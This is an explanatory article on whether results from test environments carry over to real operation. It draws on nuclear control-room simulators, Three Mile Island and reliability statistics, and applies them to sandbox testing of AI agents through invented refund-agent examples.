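# When test results carry over to real operation: simulators, safety-critical procedures and AI agents

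## Why safety-critical systems are tested in stand-ins for real operation

Before a nuclear plant adopts a new emergency procedure, or a company releases a new AI agent, somebody has to judge how it will perform in real operation. Trying it there first may be dangerous, too expensive or impossible. Engineers therefore use a test environment, which is any setting that stands in for real operation. They use the results to predict performance in the deployment setting, meaning the actual plant, users, tools and conditions in which the procedure or agent will work. In the nuclear industry, the test environment is usually a copy of a control room with a computer model of the reactor behind it. For AI agents, it is usually an isolated software environment with imitation accounts, files and customers. In both fields, the hard part is judging what a test result shows about the deployment setting.

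### Accidents and live accounts

A plant crew cannot practice on a real accident unless someone causes one, and a crew that waits for one to happen will have to handle it without that practice. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) wrote *Integrated System Validation* at Brookhaven National Laboratory for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as a guide to reviewing tests of new control rooms. They rule out accident tests on working plants as neither feasible nor practical. They add that evaluations limited to real plants would be inadequate, because such evaluations could not cover important safety aspects of how the system performs.

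Testing a system's parts separately does not remove the need for a stand-in. O'Hara and colleagues argue that a plant's performance emerges from how equipment, software and people interact, so a plant can fail even when its components are reliable. Engineers used to consider a complex system validated once they had shown that its components were reliable. O'Hara and colleagues instead propose integrated system validation, which tests how equipment, software, procedures and operators perform together, usually on a full control-room simulator.

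AI agents pose a similar difficulty. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with tools. An agent that handles refunds for a shop, for example, reads a customer's message, looks up the order, decides what the shop owes and instructs the payment system. When a model only writes text, a person can still decide whether to act on it, but when the refund agent makes a mistake, the money may be gone before anyone looks. Testing an unreleased agent on live accounts would put customers at risk without their agreement, and some of the damage, such as a leaked address or a deleted record, might be impossible to undo. The tester also cannot reset live accounts to run the same case again, or ethically arrange for a fraudster to attack a real customer.

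### Simulators, procedures and sandboxes

A full-scope simulator is a working replica of one plant's main control room. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes it in *Development, Use and Maintenance of Nuclear Power Plant Simulators* (2021) as a full set of operator panels and consoles joined to a detailed model of the plant's main systems. The crew turn the same switches they would turn at work, and the model calculates how temperatures, pressures and water levels respond.

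Crews use such simulators to practise emergency operating procedures, the written instructions they follow when something has gone badly wrong. A typical step tells the operator to check a reading, act if it is outside a limit, and otherwise go on to another step. Plants also test the procedures themselves on the simulator, which the IAEA says helps to ensure that they are accurate and effective before the plant adopts them.

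The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, showed how much can depend on what a simulator leaves out. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor system. Pressure fell, water turned to steam, and the steam forced water up into the pressurizer, a tank whose level the crew used to judge how much water the whole system held. The gauge read high, so the operators thought there was too much water when the core was short of it. One operator, whose testimony O'Hara and colleagues reprint, said he had used the emergency procedure to interpret the gauge, and that the procedure covered only the accidents its designers had foreseen.

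The crew at Three Mile Island had trained partly on a simulator at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that this simulator differed significantly from the real console, and that before the accident nobody had programmed it to reproduce the conditions the crew faced. It could not show the pressurizer level rising while coolant pressure fell. The IAEA lists training on a simulator unlike the real control room among the factors that contributed to the accident.

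The simulator lacked fidelity, which is how closely a test environment reproduces the features of the real setting that affect performance. In *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, O'Hara and Wachtel judge a simulator by whether it covers the whole control room or only selected systems, whether its panels match the plant's in appearance and position, and whether its displays and plant model respond as the real ones would. A simulator can do well on all three and still copy a different plant from the one its trainees will operate. A 1981 industry standard required simulators to match a "reference plant" closely, but the NRC noted in its account of work on training simulators that nothing required this to be the trainees' own plant. The IAEA reported that by 2021 almost every plant site had at least one full-scope simulator modelled on a specific plant.

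Fidelity concerns the test setting, while representativeness is how well the tested people, conditions and tasks reflect those of real operation. O'Hara and colleagues treat the two separately because the control panels are the same in every trial and can be copied, whereas operators and accidents vary. No test can include all of them, so the tester has to choose a sample. A perfect replica staffed only by the plant's most senior operators would have high fidelity but poor representativeness.

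The stand-in environment used to test an AI agent is called a sandbox. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) traces the term to computer security, where it means running an untrusted program with restricted permissions so that it cannot reach the rest of the machine. In AI, the term has spread to simulators, attack ranges, digital copies of physical equipment and supervised legal pilots. The paper defines an AI sandbox as a controlled and instrumented environment with explicit means of isolating the system, monitoring it, intervening and keeping evidence. A sandbox for the refund agent might include a copy of the shop's order database, a payment system that moves no money, and a second AI model playing the customer. Isolation protects the outside world during the test, but it does not by itself make the results informative, because a well-isolated sandbox can still be a poor imitation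 of the shop.

### Validation and the sim-to-real gap

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which shows that it does its job acceptably in its intended use. For a reactor's emergency procedure, verification includes confirming that every valve number matches a label on the panel, while validation tests whether a crew under pressure can cool the reactor with the procedure. Likewise, the refund agent may stay within every limit in its specification and still refund customers the wrong amount because the specification overlooked a common kind of order. *System Validation*, an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, treats validation as running alongside development, with a final round once the complete system is assembled. Test environments are used mostly for validation, which is why their likeness to the intended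 use matters so much.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's performance in the test environment and its performance in deployment. The term comes from robotics, where engineers often train a controller in simulation because a simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without breaking. When they move the controller to a physical robot, the friction, sensor noise and delays never exactly match the simulation. Two papers apply the term to AI agents. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) argues that the whole problem of testing agents is the same one roboticists face, and that agent developers have neglected the methods robotics already has. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures one part of the gap. It compares 31 AI models playing the user with 451 real people on a standard test of customer-service agents, and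 finds that the simulated users made the work easier and so inflated the agents' success rates.

A gap of this kind can produce a false clearance, in which a system meets a requirement in the test environment but later fails the same requirement in deployment. How much the gap matters depends on what the tester wants to conclude, and it does not invalidate every use of the test.

### Four claims a test may have to support

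Suppose the shop wants to replace its refund agent and is worried about money going to the wrong account. The tester runs the old and new agents on the same 1,000 sandboxed requests. In this invented example, 10% of the test requests involve foreign accounts, compared with 40% of the shop's real requests.

| Share of requests with money sent to the wrong account | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
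| Domestic requests | 3% | 1% |
| Foreign requests | 3% | 9% |
| Test mix (10% foreign) | 3% | 1.8% |
| Real mix (40% foreign) | 3% | 4.2% |

The easiest claim to support is that one system is better than another at the same work. Here the new agent made 18 errors and the old one made 30. The sandbox can be unrealistic in many ways without changing which agent does better, as long as it is unrealistic for both alike. If the simulated customers are unusually clear about their account numbers, and this hides half of each agent's errors, the new agent still makes fewer errors on this set of requests. Nuclear reviewers use comparisons too. O'Hara and Wachtel describe judging a new control room against a benchmark, such as an existing plant that everyone already accepts.

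To predict whether a failure will become more or less common after the switch, the tester also needs the test to have the same mix of cases as real work. When 40% of requests are foreign, the new agent misdirects more money than the old one did, even though it did better in the test, because the sandbox held too few of the cases on which the new agent is weak. Customers may also start sending the new agent requests that they never sent the old one, so even last year's traffic may be an imperfect guide.

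A claim about the error rate itself needs stronger support than either comparison. The simulated customers who hid half of each agent's errors did not change the result of either comparison, but they would make every rate in the table wrong by a factor of two. Chance also matters more. If the 1,000 requests were a random sample, 18 errors would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate anywhere from about 1.1% to 2.8%, and that range applies only to the sandbox. Yet safety rules often require a number. O'Hara and Wachtel discuss fixed requirements as well as benchmarks, and under a fixed requirement a new system must meet a figure from engineering analysis, even if it beats its predecessor.

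The last claim is that the failure will not occur. Even if the new agent had made no errors in 1,000 random requests, the data would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, or 300 misdirected refunds in every 100,000 requests. More trials would lower that upper limit but never bring it to zero, and they cover only the kinds of case that somebody thought to include. O'Hara and colleagues accept this for nuclear plants. They apply the philosopher Karl Popper's view of scientific theories to design: a design cannot be proved acceptable in all circumstances, but can only survive serious attempts to show that it fails. Assurance that the failure will not occur therefore has to come mainly from the design. If the payment system can return money only to the account that paid, safety depends on whether that restriction works and hardly at all on the agent's judgement.

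Singh and colleagues propose wording that keeps these claims separate. The tester states that a system has a certain property over a certain set of scenarios, in a named sandbox, under listed assumptions and with a stated uncertainty. The tester adds that this supports a claim about deployment but does not by itself prove it. The wording is cumbersome, but it requires the tester to write down assumptions, such as the 10% share of foreign requests, that readers would otherwise fill in with favourable guesses.

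### Shared processes

In *Methodological issues in the validation of complex human-machine systems* (1995), O'Hara and colleagues state that the logical basis for generalising from a nuclear simulator to a real plant is that both involve comparable psychological and physical processes. They take this idea from the psychologist Barry Kantowitz and explain that the field has to rely on it because engineers can compare simulator results directly with plant data for a limited set of normal operations, but mostly not for accidents. Repeating the simulator test doesn't solve this problem, since a result may recur every time on the simulator and still fail to appear in the plant.

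On this view, realism matters when it affects the processes that determine performance. The delay before a display updates may well affect them, because it changes what the crew know when they decide, but the colour of the carpet probably doesn't. O'Hara and colleagues reject partial control rooms for final validation on the same grounds. If the room has only the panels that a scenario requires, nobody loses time looking for the right display or gets distracted by the wrong one, and the test ought to reveal problems like these.

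The psychological conditions of real operation are harder to copy in a simulator than the physical ones. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985, an operator did not start a cooling method known as feed and bleed, although the procedures called for it. The method would have released radioactive water into the containment building and shut the plant for a long clean-up. O'Hara and colleagues cite the case as a conflict between production and safety. A crew in a simulator can order the same step without shutting down a real plant, so the decision would be easier even if the simulator reproduced the panels and physics exactly.

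Applying the idea to AI agents requires identifying the processes that determine an agent's performance. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* lists four, drawn from the mathematics of sequential decisions: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the world changes in response, and what counts as success. Simulated customers who write unusually clear messages change what the refund agent observes. A payment system that never times out changes how the world responds. A scoring rule that checks only whether a refund went through, and not whether the customer was owed it, changes what counts as success.

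## What a passed test says about the chance of failure in real operation

If a test environment reproduces everything that determines an agent's performance, a case that the agent passes in the test should also go well in real operation. Where it is safe to run the same cases in both settings, a tester can count how often this happens. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, did so with automated control of household lights, partly by AI agents, and defined two measures for the comparison. Verdict fidelity is the probability that a case gets the same verdict in the test and in deployment. False clearance risk is the probability that a case fails in deployment, given that it passed in the test:

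verdict fidelity = P(test verdict = deployment verdict)

false clearance risk = P(fails in deployment | passed in test)

A test can score well on the first measure and badly on the second. In the invented figures below, the shop runs its refund agent on 1,000 simple refunds and 1,000 disputed ones, first in the sandbox and then on the live system, with staff standing by to reverse any mistakes.

| | Simple refunds | Disputed refunds |
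|---|---|---|
| Passed in both | 940 | 30 |
| Passed in test, failed in deployment | 20 | 20 |
| Failed in test, passed in deployment | 10 | 10 |
| Failed in both | 30 | 940 |
| Verdict fidelity | 970/1,000 = 97% | 970/1,000 = 97% |
| False clearance risk | 20/960 = 2.1% | 20/50 = 40% |

The verdicts agree so often because the agent handles nearly all the disputes badly in both settings. But the shop will act only on the passes, and of the 50 disputes that the agent passed in the sandbox, 20 went wrong on the live system. Zhan and colleagues warn that a judge who rarely passes anything will show near-perfect agreement, and so will an auditor who drops hard-to-check cases without reporting them. They therefore record a third verdict, "abstain", when evidence from either setting is missing. They exclude those cases from both measures but include them in the published totals.

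A low false clearance risk can also be misleading. The sandbox passed 20 of the 50 simple refunds that failed in deployment, so it missed 40% of the real failures. The false clearance risk is only 2.1% because simple refunds seldom fail. If they failed more often, the same test would clear more bad cases.

### Case mix and fidelity

Before release, the tester usually has only the test column and must predict the other one. The test may contain the wrong mix of cases, as it did with the foreign accounts, or the sandbox may simulate some cases inaccurately. As another invented example, suppose the refund agent fails on 1% of routine requests and 20% of degraded ones, where the payment system is slow or part of the order record is missing.

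| | Routine requests | Degraded requests | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mix, sandbox rates | 90% of cases, 1% fail | 10% of cases, 20% fail | 2.9% |
| Real mix, sandbox rates | 60% of cases, 1% fail | 40% of cases, 20% fail | 8.6% |
| Real mix, real rates | 60% of cases, 1% fail | 40% of cases, 30% fail | 12.6% |

The rise from 2.9% to 8.6% comes from poor representativeness, since degraded requests are four times as common in the shop as in the sandbox. The rise from 8.6% to 12.6% comes from poor fidelity. Perhaps the simulated payment system recovers from a delay more neatly than the real one. The two errors compound, so the fidelity error adds four percentage points with the real mix of requests, when it would have added only one with the sandbox's mix.

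The shop can correct the first error by reweighting, which means multiplying the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of real work and adding the results. Here that gives 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%. Reweighting requires no new tests, only a count of real requests by type, which the shop may already have in its logs. It can't correct the second error, because it uses the sandbox's failure rate of 20%, and no calculation on the sandbox data would show that the real rate is 30%.

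Reweighting also magnifies the effect of chance. If the sandbox run had 1,000 requests, only 100 were degraded, and 20 failures in 100 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 13% to 29%. When degraded requests count for 40% of the total, the estimated overall failure rate ranges from about 6% to 12%.

Reweighting can't account for a condition that nobody tested, because there is no measured failure rate to reweight. If 5% of real requests arrive during a complete payment outage, and the sandbox never has one, those requests could add between zero and five percentage points to the overall failure rate. To narrow that range, the shop has to simulate an outage or find a reason in the design to expect the agent to handle one.

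### What has to stay the same between settings

Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each condition is the same in testing and in real operation. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain in general terms when such assumptions justify applying a result from one environment to another, which they call transportability. They work mainly with experiments on people, but their definitions cover any two environments.

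In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can take the effect at each age from the Los Angeles trial and weight it by New York's share of people of that age:

effect in New York = Σ over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

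This is the refund calculation with ages in place of request types.

Suppose the researchers know how well people speak the language but not how old they are. Language skill is correlated with age but doesn't change the treatment's effect, and the two cities differ in it. If New Yorkers are no older than people in Los Angeles but learn the language at a younger age, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The language data are consistent with both explanations, so the researchers need to know something about why the cities differ. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one.

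The shop could make this mistake by sorting its requests by the length of the customer's message. Real customers may write at length mainly when an order is complicated, while simulated customers write at length about everything. Many of the long messages in the sandbox would then be about easy cases, and reweighting by length would not correct for difficulty. Sorting by the number of messages in a conversation would be worse, because that number depends partly on the agent, and last year's customers were talking to the old one. Pearl and Bareinboim show in a third example that the simple formula fails when the treatment itself changes the variable used for weighting.

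Pearl and Bareinboim's method is to draw the causes and effects as a diagram and mark each mechanism that may differ between the two settings. Any unmarked mechanism is assumed to work the same way in both. For the refund agent, a mark on how often degraded requests arrive is harmless because reweighting can correct for it. A mark on how the payment system reacts to a delay is more serious, because that mechanism directly affects whether a refund fails, and only evidence from the real system can show how the two settings differ. If every mechanism is marked, nothing carries over. This is a stricter form of the nuclear engineers' view that a simulator and a plant must share the processes that determine performance. It also lets a critic point to a missing mark, whereas Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers more often "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

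### A run with no failures

The refund agent failed often enough in these examples for the tester to estimate a failure rate. Safety tests often end with no failures, and it is then useful to ask how high the failure rate could be without causing a failure in the test.

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

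(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for more than about 30 trials the bound is roughly 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.99%, or about 1 failure in 100, and after 30,000 it is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

The 95% means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being better than the bound. To say that, an assessor needs some belief about the system before the test begins.

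A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show that the failure rate is below 1% from 299 to 473.

The bound also applies only to the test's mix of cases. If 300 clean trials follow the sandbox's 90/10 split, only 30 of them involve degraded requests, and the bound for those alone is 9.5%. Degraded requests make up 40% of real work, so the clean run is compatible with an overall failure rate of 3.8%, nearly four times the bound calculated from all 300 trials. This calculation does not account for other differences between the sandbox and real operation.

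### Why repeated trials may add little

Multiplying the n probabilities together is correct only if the trials are independent. Suppose ten control-room crews each run the same drill 30 times without a failure, which makes 300 trials. If success depends almost entirely on a crew's training, a crew that passes once will pass every time. The test then contains only ten independent observations, and up to 26% of crews might fail, rather than 1%. Real crews vary more than this from one attempt to the next, so the correct bound lies between those two figures. But crews also remember earlier attempts, so later trials partly test their memory of the drill.

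Devices and AI agents raise the same difficulty. Thirty trials on one smart lamp share its firmware, its wiring and its position in the room. An agent with its randomness switched off may answer the same request in nearly the same way each time. In one part of their household study, Zhan and colleagues held eight sessions of twelve trials each, and six sessions produced identical patterns of results. They warn that repeated trials on one deployment do not count as independent deployments. To learn about other homes, crews or shops, the tester has to sample them.

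Failures can cluster even when every trial is different. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons. The inputs that make a program fail may lie close together, so a system that enters that region stays there for a while. A first failure may corrupt the program's memory and cause the next one. Or conditions may steadily worsen, as when an aircraft flies further into a storm. Salako and Zhao replace the assumption of independence with a model in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous trial failed, and apply it to nuclear plants and self-driving cars.

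Salako and Zhao find that, in some circumstances, a run with no failures should give an assessor less confidence than a run with a few. A few isolated failures among many successes are at least some evidence that failures don't come in clusters, and a run with no failures can't provide that evidence. They also find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless. They don't dismiss the simple bound, but an assessor who uses it needs a reason to think the trials are close to independent.

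### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Bounds like 1 in 10,000 are far too weak for some systems. Regulators have required critical systems on civil airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this isn't extravagant, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They argue that nobody can show by testing that software meets this requirement.

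They start with the best possible news, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and they grant that the test conditions were realistic. They treat the program's unknown failure rate as constant and begin with every possible rate equally plausible. After t₀ clean hours, the probability that the program survives a further t hours works out as

P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

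When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester would first have to observe a billion hours without a failure. That would take about 114,000 years, or 114 years with a thousand copies running at once.

Fixing the faults found in testing improves reliability more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini examined test records from a command and control system whose developers repaired a fault after each failure. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A repair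 may also introduce a new fault.

An assessor could start with some confidence in the program rather than complete ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence someone would need beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the program had an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor had to put that chance at 46% before the test started, so the test added only four percentage points.

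Littlewood and Strigini then looked for other evidence that could justify such confidence. A developer's record gives limited support. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12, even assuming that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody knows how to measure that resemblance for software. Several teams can write separate versions of a program so that the other versions outvote one version's mistakes, but in experiments the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.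 Combining all this evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect it to bring assessors much closer to establishing a one in a billion chance of failure.

They advised designing the larger system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. They cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support a failure rate that low. A plant that needs more protection has to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

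### Prior evidence and design

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the lowest failure probability anyone can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the state of knowledge, and can change. Many readers had taken the 1993 paper to set a fixed limit of about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Faster computers had already made very long simulated tests practical. Doubt then shifts from the number of trials to the equipment that runs the test and the rule that decides whether each trial passed. They still thought their main conclusion held, and observed that requirements had grown harder to verify. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million demands, while the one proposed for a later British reactor needed 1 in a billion.

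The most developed reply is conservative Bayesian inference, which reduces how much the assessor must state about their beliefs before the test. A complete set of beliefs about every possible failure rate is difficult to state, and the details the assessor invents can determine the answer when the test has no failures. Zhao and colleagues instead ask the assessor only how confident they are, before the test, that the system meets an ambitious engineering goal. The method then considers every set of beliefs consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

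For a self-driving car, the target is to show with 95% confidence that fatal accidents are no more frequent than with human drivers, who have about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles. An assessor who is only 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

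The difference is easier to see in odds. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% already has odds of 9 to 1, so the road test only has to roughly double them. For an assessor who starts at 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, and the test has to multiply them by 171. Each clean mile raises the odds by the same tiny proportion for both assessors.

This partly answers Littlewood and Strigini. It saves about 200 million miles of driving, but only if the assessor can defend the 90% starting confidence, and it can never support a claim that the car is safer than the engineering goal in the starting belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car. This subsystem is separate from the car's machine learning, and engineers can verify it by conventional means. The road test then checks this argument about the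 design. The 90% would be much harder to justify for a system whose safety depends entirely on a learned model.

The same method can be applied to evidence from somewhere else. Suppose that the car has driven 69 million clean miles in city A and the company wants to make the same claim in city B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous than A, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million more clean miles in B. At 80% it needs about 170 million, far more than it needed in A, because the company had strong evidence about the car's design for A and has only a comparison for B. Beyond a certain point, extra clean miles in A weaken the case for B, because they begin to favour the possibility that A is exceptionally safe and B is not. The same reasoning applies if city A is a sandbox and city B is the live shop, so a very long perfect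 record in a sandbox may be a sign that the sandbox is too easy.

Prior evidence also has to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can interrupt needlessly or fail to interrupt when it should, and an operating log may record that it made an error without recording which kind. They find that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. The kind of error is hard to record because, when the car brakes and no accident follows, someone has to work out whether there would have been one without braking.

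According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article, some engineers reject this approach because they think nobody can put a meaningful probability on a design fault, and that asking for one invites self-deception. Others conclude from the 1993 paper that, since nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, certifying aircraft software by good practice alone must be acceptable. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level, but also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. Littlewood and Strigini reply to both groups that choosing between certification methods means judging which one leads to fewer accidents, and that this is a question about probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. They seem to be right, but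 the probabilities are still hard to estimate.

They also suggest that good engineering practice is better evidence for the absence of faults than for any particular failure rate. For a simple safeguard, such as the restriction on where refunds can go, the assessor can then ask how likely it is to work as intended, and make the cautious assumption that the system fails whenever the safeguard doesn't:

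P(failure) ≤ P(failure if the assumption holds) + P(the assumption does not hold)

The 1993 paper recommends accounting for assumptions in this way, and the method also works for assumptions about a test environment. Suppose the shop concludes from 30,000 clean trials that its agent fails on at most 0.01% of requests, provided the sandbox imitates the payment system properly, and its engineers estimate a 1% chance that it doesn't. Adding the two gives a cautious total of 1.01%. Another 30,000 trials in the same sandbox would reduce only the 0.01%, while a day spent comparing the simulated payment system with the real one might reduce the 1%.

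## Four conditions for generalising from a control-room simulator

Treating a test environment as close enough to real operation involves several assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold. In *Integrated System Validation* (NUREG/CR-6393), published by the NRC in January 1997, O'Hara and colleagues sort these assumptions into four conditions for tests of nuclear control rooms. System representation requires the simulator, crews and operating conditions to resemble those of the plant. Performance representation requires the validation team to measure the right things and set sensible pass marks. Test design validity requires the team to run the trials without distorting the results. Statistical conclusion validity requires the data to support a prediction about crews and situations outside the test.

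O'Hara and colleagues adapted these conditions from work by Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell on experiments in the field, where researchers can't control everything that affects the outcome. Researchers usually change one or two factors and hold the rest constant to find out what each one does. A validation team instead lets all the important factors vary and checks that performance stays within limits, looking for the effect of a single factor only after something has gone wrong. If any condition isn't met, the team may approve a design that will fail in the plant (a false clearance) or reject one that would have worked.

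### The simulator

System representation requires the simulator to meet the three standards described earlier, which O'Hara and Wachtel call completeness (covering the whole control room), physical fidelity (looking like it) and functional fidelity (behaving like it). Completeness affects the equipment as well as the crew, because a full control room handles much more data than a partial one, and the extra load may slow the screens.

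Physical fidelity also covers the procedures and communication equipment, and functional fidelity includes details such as how long a screen takes to redraw. The Babcock & Wilcox simulator would have lacked functional fidelity even if its panels had looked exactly like the real ones.

Some important work happens outside the control room. For complex actions that need precise timing, O'Hara and colleagues suggest a simulation or mock-up with realistic lighting, noise and protective clothing. For a simple action, such as turning a key switch, the team can estimate how long a worker would take to receive the instruction, reach the panel, unlock it, act and report back. The team then builds that delay into the simulation so that the control-room crew waits as long as it would in the plant.

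### What the simulator rules leave out

The simulators that American plants use to train and examine operators already have to meet fidelity rules. The industry standard is ANSI/ANS-3.5, and O'Hara and colleagues recommend its 1985 edition as a guide for validation simulators too. That edition requires a full-scope simulator to respond as the plant is expected to in normal and abnormal conditions. The federal regulation on simulators for operator licensing, 10 CFR 55.46, requires a simulator modelled on a specific plant to respond as that plant would to operators' actions and to the conditions the simulator is designed to handle. Plant owners must keep testing their simulators and correct the discrepancies they find.

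A simulator can meet these rules and still be unsuitable for validation. The 1985 standard allows some differences in panels and surroundings, but O'Hara and colleagues want a validation simulator to have more fidelity than training may need, and they want a reason why each remaining difference should not affect performance. They also warn against relying on the standard's list of malfunctions, because a new design may have components that fail in new ways. Similarly, the regulation covers only the conditions that the simulator's designers had in mind, so a compliant simulator may be unable to reproduce an accident that nobody foresaw.

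The rules also cover only the machine. They don't specify which crews and scenarios make a fair sample for judging a new design, or how well those crews have to perform for the design to pass.

### Crews and operating conditions

Every person and scenario in the validation sample has to be realistic. Engineers who stand in for operators don't meet this requirement, because they know how the designers meant the controls to work and so may get around a confusing display without noticing that it is confusing.

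Licensed operators can be a poor sample too. O'Hara and colleagues advise against using only volunteers, choosing crews for their good reputation, or bringing back people who took part in earlier evaluations of the design. They cite a warning that highly experienced and motivated people "tend to perform well with almost any reasonable system". The sample should reflect the range of experience, qualifications and age among the people who will run the plant. It should also consist of whole crews, because the test measures crew performance. Even a good sample can stop being representative if the plant later changes its qualification requirements.

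A team makes a similar mistake with scenarios if it tests only design-basis accidents, which are the accidents that the designers had to plan for. O'Hara and Wachtel explain that the design basis for nuclear plants is a single failure, while experience shows that multiple failures are frequent. Plants rely on their operators to deal with the difference, so a test limited to the design basis leaves out some of the situations in which the operators matter most. O'Hara and colleagues recommend sampling from three groups of conditions:

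| What varies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Plant conditions | Start-up and shutdown, failed instruments, loss of outside power, a broken steam line, several failures at once |
| Tasks | Actions that a risk analysis identifies as critical, following procedures, diagnosing a fault that no procedure covers, working with staff outside the control room |
| Situational factors | Sudden rises and falls in workload, fatigue, noise, poor lighting, situations designed to provoke mistakes |

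One scenario can combine several of these difficulties. In an invented example, a tired night crew loses the water supply to the steam generators soon after taking over the shift, and one of the displays it needs has also failed. O'Hara and colleagues cite a warning in an American standard that test designers tend to avoid such scenarios and prefer ones that should end well, are easy to run or resemble textbook accidents.

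### Measures of performance

O'Hara and colleagues argue that an evaluation of a control room must measure whether the crew kept the reactor within its safety limits, but that this is not enough because skilled operators can make up for a poor design. A crew might cool the reactor in time only by working at a pace it could not sustain, and the plant data would show a success. If the crew failed, the same data might not show whether it had misread a gauge or skipped a step.

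Performance representation therefore requires measures of the people as well as the plant. The team records how long each task took and which steps the crew missed or got wrong. It also measures the operators' workload and their situation awareness (how accurately they understand the state of the plant). O'Hara and colleagues use Three Mile Island to show why these measures matter. The operators there misunderstood the state of the plant, which led them to take the wrong actions, and the plant eventually lost critical safety functions.

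Measuring only the plant or only the operators is one of the main threats to this condition. Others include taking a single reading of something that changes over time, such as heart rate, and switching workload scales halfway through the trials. Measurement may also change how the operators perform. For example, a tester may assess situation awareness by asking operators questions during a scenario. If the tester asks about the level in a particular tank, an operator who had forgotten that tank will look at it and may discover a leak. The crew then does better than it would have in the plant, where nobody would have asked.

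### Setting a pass mark

A validation team can set a pass mark by using a fixed requirement, such as a time limit for starting a pump. It can also use another control room as a benchmark, provided that it measures both rooms in the same way under similar conditions. O'Hara and colleagues describe two other options. The team can use norms, which come from the scores of many earlier systems. For example, the aerospace industry has used certain workload scales often enough to know which scores are acceptable. The team can also let specialists decide what is acceptable.

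A validation needs a mixture of these because the measures differ. Engineers can calculate from physics how quickly a crew must restore cooling, but not how much mental effort is too much. A benchmark from an accepted plant can set that limit, but it also carries over the old control room's faults. If operators there were already overloaded, a new design that overloads its operators equally can still pass.

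At an expert workshop on validation in February 2015, John O'Hara reported that validation teams still struggled to set pass marks for situation awareness and other mental states, and to decide how large a difference from a benchmark should worry them. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) held the workshop and published the proceedings as *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017).

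### Running the trials

A team with the right simulator, crews, scenarios and measures can still spoil the test by running the trials badly. If the briefing warns operators that the procedures may mislead them, they will read the procedures with unusual suspicion. If crews receive different briefings, their results will vary for reasons unrelated to the control room and be harder to interpret.

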